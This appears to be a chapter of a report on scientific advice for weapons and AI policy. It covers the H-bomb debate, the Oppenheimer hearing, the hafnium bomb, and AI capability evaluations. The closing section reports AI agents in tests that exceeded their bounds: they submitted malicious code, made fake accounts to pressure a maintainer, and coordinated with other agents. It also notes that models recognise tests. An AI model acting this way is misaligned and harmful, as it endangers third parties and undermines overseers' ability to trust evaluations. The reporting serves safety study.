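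Bundy, who later became Oppenheimer's friend, offers this guess about motive reluctantly. Oppenheimer had already changed his mind about the Super more than once since the war, so he may not have needed a feud to change it again. The evidence about Lilienthal is better. He had come to regard Strauss as a dirty fighter who took disagreements to powerful people elsewhere instead of settling them within the Commission. He was also tired and wanted to leave government. According to Bundy, Lilienthal did not look for a compromise, even though Strauss and Dean were proposing to talk to Moscow before building anything.

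The middle course Bundy has in mind is a ban on thermonuclear tests. Each government would have promised not to set off any thermonuclear explosion large enough to enter the international atmosphere, but theoretical work could have continued. The agreement would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, because the United States could have watched for tests with the methods that had detected the first Soviet atomic explosion.

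To see that an agreement not to test might work, somebody had to combine what scientists, diplomats and politicians knew. Scientists knew that they could detect a test from far away, and that no country could be sure its weapon worked without one. Diplomats knew that Moscow would not accept intrusive inspection, and politicians knew that no president could defend an agreement he could not verify. No agency was responsible for the whole problem, so the agency officials who staffed Truman's committee never combined this knowledge.

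Experience had discouraged the people best placed to see past those boundaries. Acheson, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer had led the work on the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, and had then watched the Soviet Union reject it. That autumn Oppenheimer warned Kennan that any plan less binding than the 1946 one would provoke too much argument inside the government to win approval in time. He may have been right, but the people most likely to sponsor a looser agreement thus ruled it out before anyone had studied it.

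Bundy admits that the details of his test ban partly reflect hindsight and that Stalin might well have refused it. He complains only that nobody examined the idea, which would have taken a few weeks of staff work. He gives Truman a large share of the blame because he thinks analysis of such matters is seldom more thorough than the president requires. Truman required his advisers to tell him whether the Russians could build the bomb, and they did. A leader who wants a third option probably has to assign a specific person to work it out.

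### The hearing on Oppenheimer's clearance, 1954

Strauss became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1953. That November, William Borden, who had helped McMahon write to Truman, told the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. President Eisenhower cut Oppenheimer off from secret information, and on 23 December Kenneth Nichols, the Commission's general manager, sent him a list of charges. Most of them concerned his Communist friends and connections between 1938 and 1943.

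In the final charge, Nichols wrote that Oppenheimer had reportedly opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral and political grounds, and had claimed that it was not feasible and that the country lacked the facilities and scientists to develop it. After Truman decided to proceed, Oppenheimer had reportedly continued to oppose the project, sent the General Advisory Committee's reports to senior staff at Los Alamos to turn them against it, and persuaded other scientists not to work on it. Nichols added that this opposition had "definitely slowed down" the bomb's development. In the same paragraph, he quoted the committee's estimate that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that Oppenheimer had called the weapon infeasible.

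A board of three, Gordon Gray, Thomas Morgan and Ward Evans, heard 40 witnesses in April and May 1954. All three concluded that Oppenheimer was loyal and had been discreet with secrets. They rejected the allegation that he had urged scientists not to work on the hydrogen bomb, and found that the Commission itself had directed the distribution of the reports. Gray and Morgan still recommended against restoring his clearance. One of their four reasons was that they found his conduct in the hydrogen bomb programme "disturbing". They believed that a concerted effort would have begun earlier if he had supported the programme enthusiastically. Evans dissented, writing that nothing in the testimony showed Oppenheimer had hindered the bomb's development.

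Gray and Morgan also thought that government advisers should give advice "uncolored and uninfluenced by considerations of an emotional character", a view that Time reprinted. Anyone advising on policy, they wrote, should also be genuinely convinced that the country could not safely have less than "the strongest possible offensive capabilities". These standards conflict, because a scientist could keep emotion out of the advice and still reject that military doctrine. A physicist who calculated that the existing atomic bombs were sufficient would have met the first standard but failed the second, as Bundy remarks Eisenhower would have.

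Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, asked how a scientist could risk advising the government if a later board might weigh "the degree of his enthusiasm for some official program". The Council of the American Physical Society made a similar objection in a statement printed in Physics Today that July, warning that an adviser who feared such treatment might give advice that was "politically safe rather than technically valid".

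Officials then backed away from the board's reasoning. Nichols wrote that he had considered the hydrogen bomb only as it bore on Oppenheimer's truthfulness. On 29 June the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) voted four to one against Oppenheimer, citing defects of character and his continuing Communist associations, and declared that his opinions in the 1949 debate had carried no weight in its decision. Even Thomas Murray, who voted with the majority, wrote in his opinion that government cannot command a citizen's enthusiasm. Henry Smyth, who cast the only vote for Oppenheimer, pointed out that years of surveillance had turned up no indication that Oppenheimer had ever given away a secret.

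The commissioners made one criticism that matters for anyone who chairs a committee. Oppenheimer had left Glenn Seaborg's letter about the Super out of the committee's report, and at the hearing he first testified that he had not known Seaborg's view. Evans thought Oppenheimer had honestly forgotten the letter. The commissioners learned only in 1954 that Seaborg, the committee's absent member, had leaned toward developing the weapon.

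Garrison and the physicists offered plausible predictions, but nobody has shown how many scientists softened their advice after 1954. The Commission said in June that Oppenheimer's opinions did not matter, but its general manager had included them in the charges the previous December. Strauss, one of Oppenheimer's main opponents in 1949, had chosen the board and received reports from FBI wiretaps of the defence lawyers. The government could have dropped Oppenheimer as an adviser much more quietly. His contract was due to expire on 30 June, the day after the decision, and his side had proposed restoring his clearance and not using him until then. Strauss and Nichols refused. In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the Commission had broken its own rules.

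The hearing also made it harder to know what the 1949 advice had meant. Under questioning, Oppenheimer said that the majority's call never to produce the bomb was an exhortation, and that the committee had later told the Commission it would not hold to that position if the enemy were probably pursuing the bomb too. Galison and Bernstein, however, conclude that in 1949 he and Conant opposed the Super even if the Soviet Union built it. Oppenheimer was defending his clearance, which gave him a strong reason to remember his advice as more flexible than it was. Advisers who expect such questioning also have a reason to give vague advice.

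### Two commissions on AI

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to consider how to "advance the development" of AI for national security (quoted in JURIST's *US commission recommends against banning AI military weapons*, 2021). That task let the commissioners discuss how fast and how carefully to proceed, but gave them little reason to ask whether to proceed at all. They worked much more openly than the advisers of 1949. They asked for public comments in May 2020, and GCRI, FLI and CHAI (2020), three groups concerned with catastrophic risk and AI safety, sent a joint reply. In January 2021 the commissioners discussed autonomous weapons in public before finishing their report.

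An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of the final report of 2021, the commissioners opposed a global ban on such weapons, for three main reasons:

- Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on what they were.
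- Nobody could verify compliance without short-notice access to the code inside other countries' weapons, which states would be unlikely to allow.
- Russia and China would probably make empty promises, so a treaty would mainly restrain countries that obey international law.

They also expected benefits, since better target recognition might save civilians by reducing mistaken attacks. They were open to limits on particular kinds of weapon if governments found a way to verify compliance, and they recommended research into verification.

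Critics attacked different parts of this argument. A commentary in Just Security objected that the commission had not looked hard enough at what unpredictable weapons might do to civilians, given that their users do not choose the specific target. The commissioners' partial answer was that a human should authorise each engagement, and do so more often in a changing place such as a city than under the sea. That helps only if the weapon behaves as its tests suggested. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* objected that the commissioners had turned distrust of China and Russia into a reason to race ahead. They could reply that a promise nobody can check gives little protection, whatever one's own intentions.

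But they did not apply that principle everywhere. They urged the United States to seek pledges from Russia and China that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. They admitted that nobody could verify these pledges, but argued that the pledges could still be stabilising, since a country that trusts its rivals not to automate has less reason to do so itself. The two positions are compatible if governments are less tempted to automate nuclear launch than to give drones more autonomy, which seems likely. But then the case against a ban depends on how strong the temptation is for each kind of weapon, and showing that compliance can't be verified is not enough to settle it.

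Governments have since acted on the nuclear recommendation. The US Defense Department's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control such decisions. The commissioners had reported that Chinese participants in unofficial talks hesitated to say China would make this commitment, so China proved more willing than those talks had suggested.

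Also in November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security effects of economic relations with China, recommended a programme to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at all kinds of mental work. The programme would be modelled on the Manhattan Project, the American effort that built the atomic bomb. The commission wanted Congress to fund long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and to give their supplies the highest defence priority.

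One objection came from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the earlier AI commission. It argued that rivals would respond if the United States pursued a lasting advantage, and might sabotage the project. CNAS's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead called for humility, because nobody knew whether AGI was possible or whether humans could control it. It also criticised framing the debate as one between optimists and doomers. Supporters of a race can answer that whoever gets AGI first might keep the advantage permanently, so waiting to be sure could mean losing. The Joint Chiefs reasoned in much the same way in 1949. The strength of the argument depends on the evidence that the rival is also racing.

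In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order directed the Energy Department to use AI to speed up scientific research, a narrower goal than the commission's race to AGI.

### Advice without recommendations

The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations. It summarises the evidence on what AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the available safeguards work, and leaves governments to decide what to do. This is close to the report that Oppenheimer said his committee could have written. Governments that disagree about policy can all use the AI report, and its writers are less likely to be accused of bending the science to fit a cause.

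The rule has drawbacks. Experts still exercise judgement when they choose which risks to cover and how much weight to give weak evidence, but readers may find that judgement harder to spot when the experts make no recommendation. Governments that rely on such a panel alone may also end up well informed about the danger but with nobody assigned to work out their options.

### Questions to ask of a report

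**Does the advice separate whether something will work from whether to do it?** A reader should be able to accept the first judgment and reject the second. The commissioners of 1949 did this better than most, because they signed a common list of premises and then wrote separate opinions.

**What is its evidence about the rival?** The AI commissioners doubted that Russia and China would use autonomous weapons lawfully. They cited a lack of published procedures, the poor performance of Russian ground robots in Syria, and a Chinese manufacturer's advertising for an armed drone. This evidence is reason to worry about carelessness, but it is little help in predicting whether either government would keep a treaty. It helps if advisers also state what evidence would change their minds.

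**Who would gain from the advice?** Besides Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, the AI commission included Andy Jassy of Amazon's cloud business and Safra Catz, the head of Oracle, according to Information Age's *US urged to ignore AI weapons ban*. Such companies could expect to sell to a government that bought more AI. But their executives also knew things about the technology that few officials did, and excluding them would have deprived the commission of that knowledge. A report can at least state its writers' interests beside their recommendations, including when the writers campaign for a ban.

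**Does the advice offer more than two options?** Advisers can easily list racing and renouncing because each already has supporters. The useful alternatives tend to be partial, such as continuing theoretical work while agreeing not to test, or banning one kind of weapon whose use other countries can detect. If advisers dismiss one of these in a sentence, the leader should ask who studied it and for how long.

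## Finding out whether a weapon is possible without building it

The General Advisory Committee was right that only a test would prove the Super possible, but advisers can be right about this and still overlook how much someone could learn beforehand. A bomb works only if every step in it works, so one bad step rules out a design, and physicists can sometimes find that step with pencil and paper.

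Researchers can investigate whether a weapon is possible without building it by listing the design's assumptions and asking how each could be checked. Calculation is enough when physicists understand the process well and the result is not close. If the design fails even when every uncertain value is set in its favor, better data will not change the conclusion. Some answers depend on a quantity that nobody has measured, such as how readily two nuclei fuse, so someone has to measure it, often in a laboratory with a tiny amount of material. A full demonstration is necessary when the steps affect one another in ways too complicated to calculate. No method can rule out a design that nobody has thought of.

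### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might burn up the atmosphere. The explosion might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse, releasing enough energy to fuse the nuclei around them, until the reaction had spread around the world. Nobody could safely test this by setting off a bomb. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, report that Hans Bethe, who went on to lead the theoretical division at Los Alamos, thought the chance very low. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," Bethe said in a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus. He had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. Oppenheimer was worried enough to take a train from California to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Compton later recalled that they concluded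 further experiments were needed to confirm that the air was safe.

When the first atomic bomb exploded, in the Trinity test of July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The physicists went ahead based on estimates. In an account quoted on the historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog, James Conant said the flash lasted so much longer than he expected that for an instant he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

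Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, wrote out the argument in a secret report of August 1946, a year after the test. Burning can spread only if the reactions produce energy faster than the hot air loses it as radiation. They therefore calculated a ratio, which they called the safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

The air could burn only if this number fell below 1. Nobody knew the true rate of production, so the three men chose a high one by assuming, in effect, that any two nitrogen nuclei that overcame their electrical repulsion and touched would react. Even then, losses exceeded production at every temperature, although the margin narrowed as the air got hotter. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-propagating chain of reactions was likely,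 "whatever the temperature".

This is a good way to argue from poor data, because if the estimate of the unknown number was wrong, the air was probably safer than the calculation suggested. But it doesn't protect against errors from anything the authors left out. They admitted a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way and called further work "highly desirable".

Some of that work followed in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the government wanted the data. They found that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than the 1946 report had assumed. In 1979 two Livermore scientists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain such an explosion under any circumstances. They found that igniting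 the oceans would require about twenty times as much deuterium in the water and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

The physicists of 1945 were right, but they took a risk by setting off the explosion before measuring the reaction in an accelerator. The measurement would have endangered nobody and was the obvious thing to do first. The war and a shortage of people explain this order but don't fully justify it. In March 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman, who was worried about a planned underwater test, objected that to an outsider the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he was right that people who propose such an experiment should give everyone else a better argument than their own confidence.

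### The Super fails and another design works

Bethe says in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that there was "no clear technical program" to follow when Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. The scientists were still relying on assumptions from 1946. Los Alamos had wanted to check them with a full calculation, but no existing machine could do it in a reasonable time. Bethe recalls in *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb* (written in 1954, published in 1982) that the staff began planning the calculation in September 1948 and had almost finished the mathematics by December 1949. Adequate computers arrived in mid-1952.

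Early in 1950, Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant, Cornelius Everett, worked out on Ulam's initiative roughly how much tritium the Super would need. It was far more than Teller's group had assumed. Reactors could make tritium only by giving up many times its weight in plutonium, so the Super might not have been worth the atomic weapons given up to build it. That summer Ulam and Fermi studied whether the deuterium would keep burning once ignited. They found that it probably would not, unless the nuclei fused two or three times more readily than measurements showed. In 1951, James Tuck's group at Los Alamos made more accurate measurements and found that the nuclei fused even less readily than the earlier ones had shown.

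In August 1950, six months after Truman's order, Los Alamos still could not say whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible or made economic sense. Most of the laboratory was preparing for Greenhouse George, a test held in May 1951. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* quotes Teller, who later compared the test to a pilot plant and said that nobody could have gone forward with confidence without it. Bethe thought it mainly confirmed a step that nobody had seriously doubted. The General Advisory Committee expected it to succeed but considered it irrelevant, because the problem was in a different step. Bethe and the committee were surely right about the original Super, since a partial experiment is worth little unless it tests the weakest part of the design.

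According to Bethe, Teller was desperate by the end of 1950 and had only complicated schemes for rescuing the old design. Between January and May 1951, Teller and Ulam found a new one. Ulam arrived at his part of it while studying fission weapons. In June the General Advisory Committee met at Princeton with the commissioners and the Los Alamos scientists, and everyone there favoured pursuing the new design. Oppenheimer later testified that the committee would never have opposed the bomb in 1949 if this design had been proposed then, which is hard to reconcile with the majority's view that nobody should ever build one.

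In 1949 both sides in Washington argued mainly about a design that nobody ever built. Research showed that it would not work, and further research produced a different one that worked.

Teller and Ulam had the new idea before the Greenhouse George test, although many early accounts credited it to the test's success. Preparing for the test may still have helped them. Bethe (1952), in *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program*, traced part of the idea to theoretical work that began with the choice of device for George. In his later article, he allowed only a "vague connection", which nobody had foreseen. If Bethe's earlier version is closer to the truth, an experiment that answered no important question still helped create the weapon. A government that allows partial experiments in order to learn should expect the people preparing them to invent things as well.

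Bethe called the invention largely accidental. He wrote that the 1950 calculations would have led nearly every scientist to give up, and that only Teller's persistence kept the work going. Bethe had a stake in the dispute, since he had defended the committee's position at Los Alamos in 1950 and wrote the later article in some anger. Teller complained in August 1952 that the work had gone much too slowly, but even he accepted that Ulam's calculations had shown the old design to be wrong.

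*The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) argues that scientists could have done both the decisive calculations and the measurements before Truman decided. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that the data for the calculations had been available earlier. Richard Garwin, who designed the experiment behind Tuck's measurements, suspected that some people, perhaps including Teller, were "happier thinking of optimistic cross-sections than getting the facts". (A cross-section measures how readily nuclei react.) Getting the results earlier might not have changed Truman's mind, because the Joint Chiefs wanted to know whether any hydrogen bomb was possible, and Ulam could show only that this design looked bad. But earlier results would have weakened the case for hurrying, and Ulam's part of the work had taken two people a few months.

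Anyone who concluded from a negative answer about the Super that no hydrogen bomb was possible would also have been wrong. Bethe warned that it would be folly to count on miracles like the idea of 1951, but it would be equally unwise to assume they won't happen, particularly in a rival's laboratory.

The new design still needed a full test. In March 1952 an unforeseen difficulty forced a major redesign, just in time for the November test. Bethe thought that a test on the earlier date Teller wanted would very probably have failed. In May he expected success on theoretical grounds but wrote that failure "would not be surprising". Foster wanted to expand the programme that year without waiting for proof, because the new approach might succeed and because, he said, the government could only assume that the Russians were as far along.

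The Ivy Mike test of 1 November 1952 showed that the weapon worked, but physicists still could not reliably calculate how large the explosion would be. Kenneth Ford, who worked on the calculations as a graduate student, recalls in the National Security Archive's *New Memoir by Participant in U.S. H-Bomb Program Sheds Light* (2015) that Mike's predicted yield was 30 per cent below the real one. The prediction for the Castle Bravo test of March 1954 was much further off. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in a caption to its reprint of Bethe (1950), *The Hydrogen Bomb*, gives the expected yield as six megatons and the actual yield as 15.

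### The hafnium bomb

In January 1999 Carl Collins, a physicist at the University of Texas at Dallas, reported that he could make a form of hafnium release its energy on demand. The material was an isomer whose nuclei hold extra energy and give it off slowly, with a half-life of 31 years. Gram for gram, it stores more energy than chemical explosives but less than the fuel of an atomic bomb. Collins later told a Pentagon panel that a golf ball filled with it would hold the energy of ten tons of explosive. If X-rays could trigger the release, somebody might make a new kind of weapon.

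Collins's team had used a dental X-ray machine and less than a microgram of the isomer. Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004) covers the experiments of the next few years.

| Date | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 1999 | Collins's group, dental X-ray machine | Gamma-ray counts a few per cent higher at two energies |
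| Spring 2001 | Argonne, Livermore and Los Alamos, with a beam about 100,000 times as intense | No effect |
| Early 2002 | Collins's group, at a Japanese synchrotron (a source of very bright X-rays) | Higher counts just above one X-ray energy |
| 2002 | The Argonne group again, with a redesigned target | No effect |

Within weeks, critics pointed out that the claim required hafnium nuclei to absorb X-rays about a million times more readily than theory predicted. They left open a slight possibility that the atom's electrons were somehow helping, which was a good reason for one careful experiment.

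Peter Zimmerman, the chief scientist of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted an expert opinion on isomers. Before he took the job, a Defense Intelligence Agency official had briefed him on them, as he describes in his 2007 essay *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb*. The Russians had shown "interest" in isomers and had a large, expensive site whose purpose American intelligence did not know. The official concluded that the site was probably for isomer research and that Russia was likely to be far ahead. This was poor reasoning, since an unexplained site could have been for almost anything.

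Zimmerman hired JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the government on defence, for $20,000, according to POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats*. He asked whether Collins had shown the effect, whether it agreed with known physics, and whether anyone was likely to make useful amounts of the isomer, or trigger it all at once, within twenty years. JASON answered no to each question. It called Collins's experiment "inconclusive, at best" and recommended a definitive one at a synchrotron, which the Argonne group then carried out.

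Collins rejected both of that group's results. He said the first target had contained aluminium that blocked the weaker X-rays. This objection was reasonable, and the team met it by removing the aluminium and repeating the experiment. Collins then said the new target held too little of the isomer. In September 2002 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre funded by the Defense Department, concluded that the 1999 paper should not have passed peer review.

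At the end of that year DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, nevertheless set up a panel on how to produce the isomer in quantity. The panel heard from Collins in May 2003. One member, William Herrmannsfeldt, begged the chairman to also invite somebody from the Argonne team, but the chairman refused because it would be "too disruptive". Herrmannsfeldt calculated that, even if all of Collins's claims were true, running a controlled power source would take about 16 units of X-ray energy for every 2.45 units recovered. An explosive would need a chain reaction, which he calculated was impossible. In August he and four other panel members asked for an independent review before any more work on applications, but DARPA did not arrange one.

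DARPA had planned to spend $30 million on the isomer over fiscal years 2004 and 2005, but cut that roughly in half in spring 2004. AIP's *Armed Services Committees Refuse to Authorize SIER Weapon Research* (2004) reports that by mid-June the armed services committees of both houses of Congress had recommended giving the programme none of the $4 million requested for 2005. The House committee cited the failed replications and objected to studying production before anyone had shown that triggering was possible. Congress soon barred the Defense Department from spending money on isomers, but the Department of Energy kept the work going. Sharon Weinberger, who wrote a book about the affair, reported in *Superbomb* (2006) that another review panel had met that spring.

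### Getting a negative result believed

A negative result can prevent an arms race between two countries if both believe it. Countries could most easily agree that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, because every government wanted that answer and the reasoning would not help anyone build a bomb. Bethe (1946) discussed the question in a magazine article in March 1946, although the Los Alamos report from that August stayed secret until 1979.

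A country that learns a weapon won't work may prefer to keep quiet. In 1952 Bethe told the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission that if the Soviet Union had followed the information from Klaus Fuchs, the spy at Los Alamos, "we can only be happy", since it would have wasted its effort on the old Super. Telling Moscow that the design was bad would have saved Soviet physicists that effort and perhaps sent them looking for a better one. But silence is also risky, because a rival still working on a hopeless weapon looks from outside much like one that is making progress, and its activity may frighten the first country into starting again.

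Governments have most reason to share a negative result when it rules out every version of a weapon and the rival can check it. The hafnium experiments nearly met both conditions. The Argonne group published its results, and any country with a synchrotron and a little of the isomer could have repeated the work. Yet the American programme continued for several years after that because its sponsors did not accept the evidence, and a government that does not believe its own scientists' negative result can hardly persuade a rival to believe it.

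One remedy is for believers and sceptics to agree, before an experiment, on what result would change their minds. The organisers of a later hafnium experiment, at Brookhaven National Laboratory, tried something like this. They asked critics for advice, on the understanding that the critics would accept a positive result if the experimenters followed it. Zimmerman proposed running the same test on ordinary hafnium and not telling the experimenters which sample was in the beam, so that they could not tune their instruments to find a signal. The organisers rejected all his suggestions and had not published the results when he wrote in 2007.

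## Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities

Physicists understood each step of the old Super well enough for Ulam to show with pencil and paper that it was a bad design. AI developers have no comparable theory, so they can't tell from a training plan whether the finished model will be able to break into a network or guide a beginner through laboratory work. They have to measure these abilities, and most of the measurements require a model that already exists.

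| When | What people can learn from | What exists by then |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Smaller models and past trends | Earlier models |
| During training | Tests on saved copies of the unfinished model | A partly trained model |
| Before release | Capability evaluations | The finished model, perhaps already in use inside the company |
| Around or after release | Trials with people | The model, and often a stronger successor |
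| After release | Observed use and incidents | The model in customers' hands |

Before a company spends the money to build a model, its only evidence about the model is a forecast, which is the weakest kind. The best evidence is a record of what people have done with the model, but that comes too late to help anyone decide whether to build it. The evidence dilemma therefore recurs at every stage of the work.

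### A capability evaluation, step by step

A company that wants to know whether its model could help a novice make a biological weapon must first decide how much help would be too much. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the "High" level of capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could have found elsewhere.

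Nobody can directly test whether a model can help make a weapon without making one, so testers use safer tasks that need some of the same skills. In biology, they might ask the model to find a mistake in a laboratory procedure or answer questions about things that experienced researchers know but rarely write down. In cybersecurity, they often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

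Testers then choose which version of the model to test. The public version may refuse dangerous requests, so they often use one that developers have trained to comply. They give it tools such as a web browser, have it attempt the tasks, and compare its scores with those of human experts or of models already on the market. A score of 60 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing whether an expert would get 50 or 90.

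A low score is easier to interpret than a high one. Wallace and colleagues note that a model that does badly in practice networks probably lacks skills it would need to attack real networks, while a model that does well in practice might still fail against them. But a low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could in the tests.

Developers can run the same tests during training. OpenAI's researchers, for example, tested a nearly finished copy of the model they were studying. A good result halfway through training is only limited evidence about the finished model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

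### Low scores and the search for the upper limit

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights. The released version scored zero on one set of written biology questions because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its ability. OpenAI's researchers trained a copy to stop refusing and to get better at biology, and that copy scored above human experts.

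A model can also score low because the testers gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Testers can be fairly sure that a low score reflects a real limit only if they have tried hard to raise it, as Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did. Developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but attackers can train the refusals away once the weights are public. To find the worst case before releasing gpt-oss, the OpenAI team fine-tuned it (trained the finished model further) to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

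The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its High level, and with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. In OpenAI's own tests, the fine-tuned model did worse overall than o3. In biology it roughly matched or slightly beat the Chinese models, and it fell short of human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. Outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, were slightly less reassuring, since the fine-tuned model about equalled o3 and beat DeepSeek's model by three to five points. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities anyone could already download. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

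OpenAI did not fine-tune the Chinese models it compared with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what an attacker could get out of those models. This made gpt-oss look like a bigger addition than it was, which favors caution in deciding whether to release it. But anyone using such scores to judge the strength of a rival's models would underestimate them, which is dangerous. The upper limit OpenAI found also depends on the training methods of 2025, and the weights will still be available when somebody invents better methods.

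To find that limit, OpenAI had to make a more dangerous model than the one it released. The added risk was probably small, because the company kept the fine-tuned weights private and a well-funded attacker could soon fine-tune the public version in a similar way. The risk would be much larger if a company did the same to its strongest unreleased model, because nobody else would have such a model and a rival could get the most dangerous version of it through a single theft.

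### Trials with people

A model that answers hard questions may still be of little help to someone who doesn't know what to ask. Researchers study this with uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model's help. They recruit people who resemble the users they worry about, usually novices, and randomly divide them into two groups. Both groups may use the internet, but only one may use AI models. Everyone attempts the same safer substitute for the dangerous task, and the researchers define success beforehand. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the models.

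In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the series | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks, but the researchers could not rule out chance for any of them. When they pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI help made success 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

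It is easy to read too much into this null result. The range includes both a modest hindrance and more than a doubling. Those percentages represent only about nine people who completed the series, four with AI and five without. Even if ten people in the AI group had completed it, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but poor evidence that they made no difference to the few who might succeed, who matter most if one success could cause a catastrophe.

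Anthropic got a more worrying result from a smaller trial with a different test, in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon and experts marked them. According to the company's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, people with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average and people with the model scored 63 per cent. Claude Opus 4 was one of the models that developers added safeguards to that year.

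The two results are compatible, since a model may help far more with writing a plan than with handling cells. The laboratory trial comes closer to measuring the real danger, but such trials are slow. By the time Hong and colleagues published, developers had released stronger models than those in the study.

In cybersecurity, a model can often do the whole task itself, so testers mostly measure the model alone rather than a novice using it. Their results also go out of date quickly. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the best models struggled to carry out complex cyber operations from start to finish. Within a year, a model attempted such an operation against a real person during a test.

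### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models to find dangers before the public encounters them. To learn the most that the models could do, it gave them open internet access and turned off some of their safety filters, according to AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. The institute had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an AI agent had acted against real people and organisations.

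*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and some of them found the messages and used what it had left. AISI contained the incident about an hour after discovering it and later confirmed that it had caused no real-world harm (AISI, 2026).

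Several ordinary mistakes contributed. The institute had not told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people, and had no system for watching the runs as they happened. The challenge was also nearly impossible, which may have pushed the agents toward unusual methods.

A test can also reach real systems by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four evaluations in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of these incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the set containing it.

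Testers can prevent most such accidents by sealing the model inside a simulation, but the model may recognise the simulation, which makes its behaviour harder to interpret. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the July attack with simulated tools, but left out GPT-6 Astra because it recognised the simulation too often. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never attacked, but it also reasoned more often that somebody might be testing its conduct, which may partly explain the improvement.

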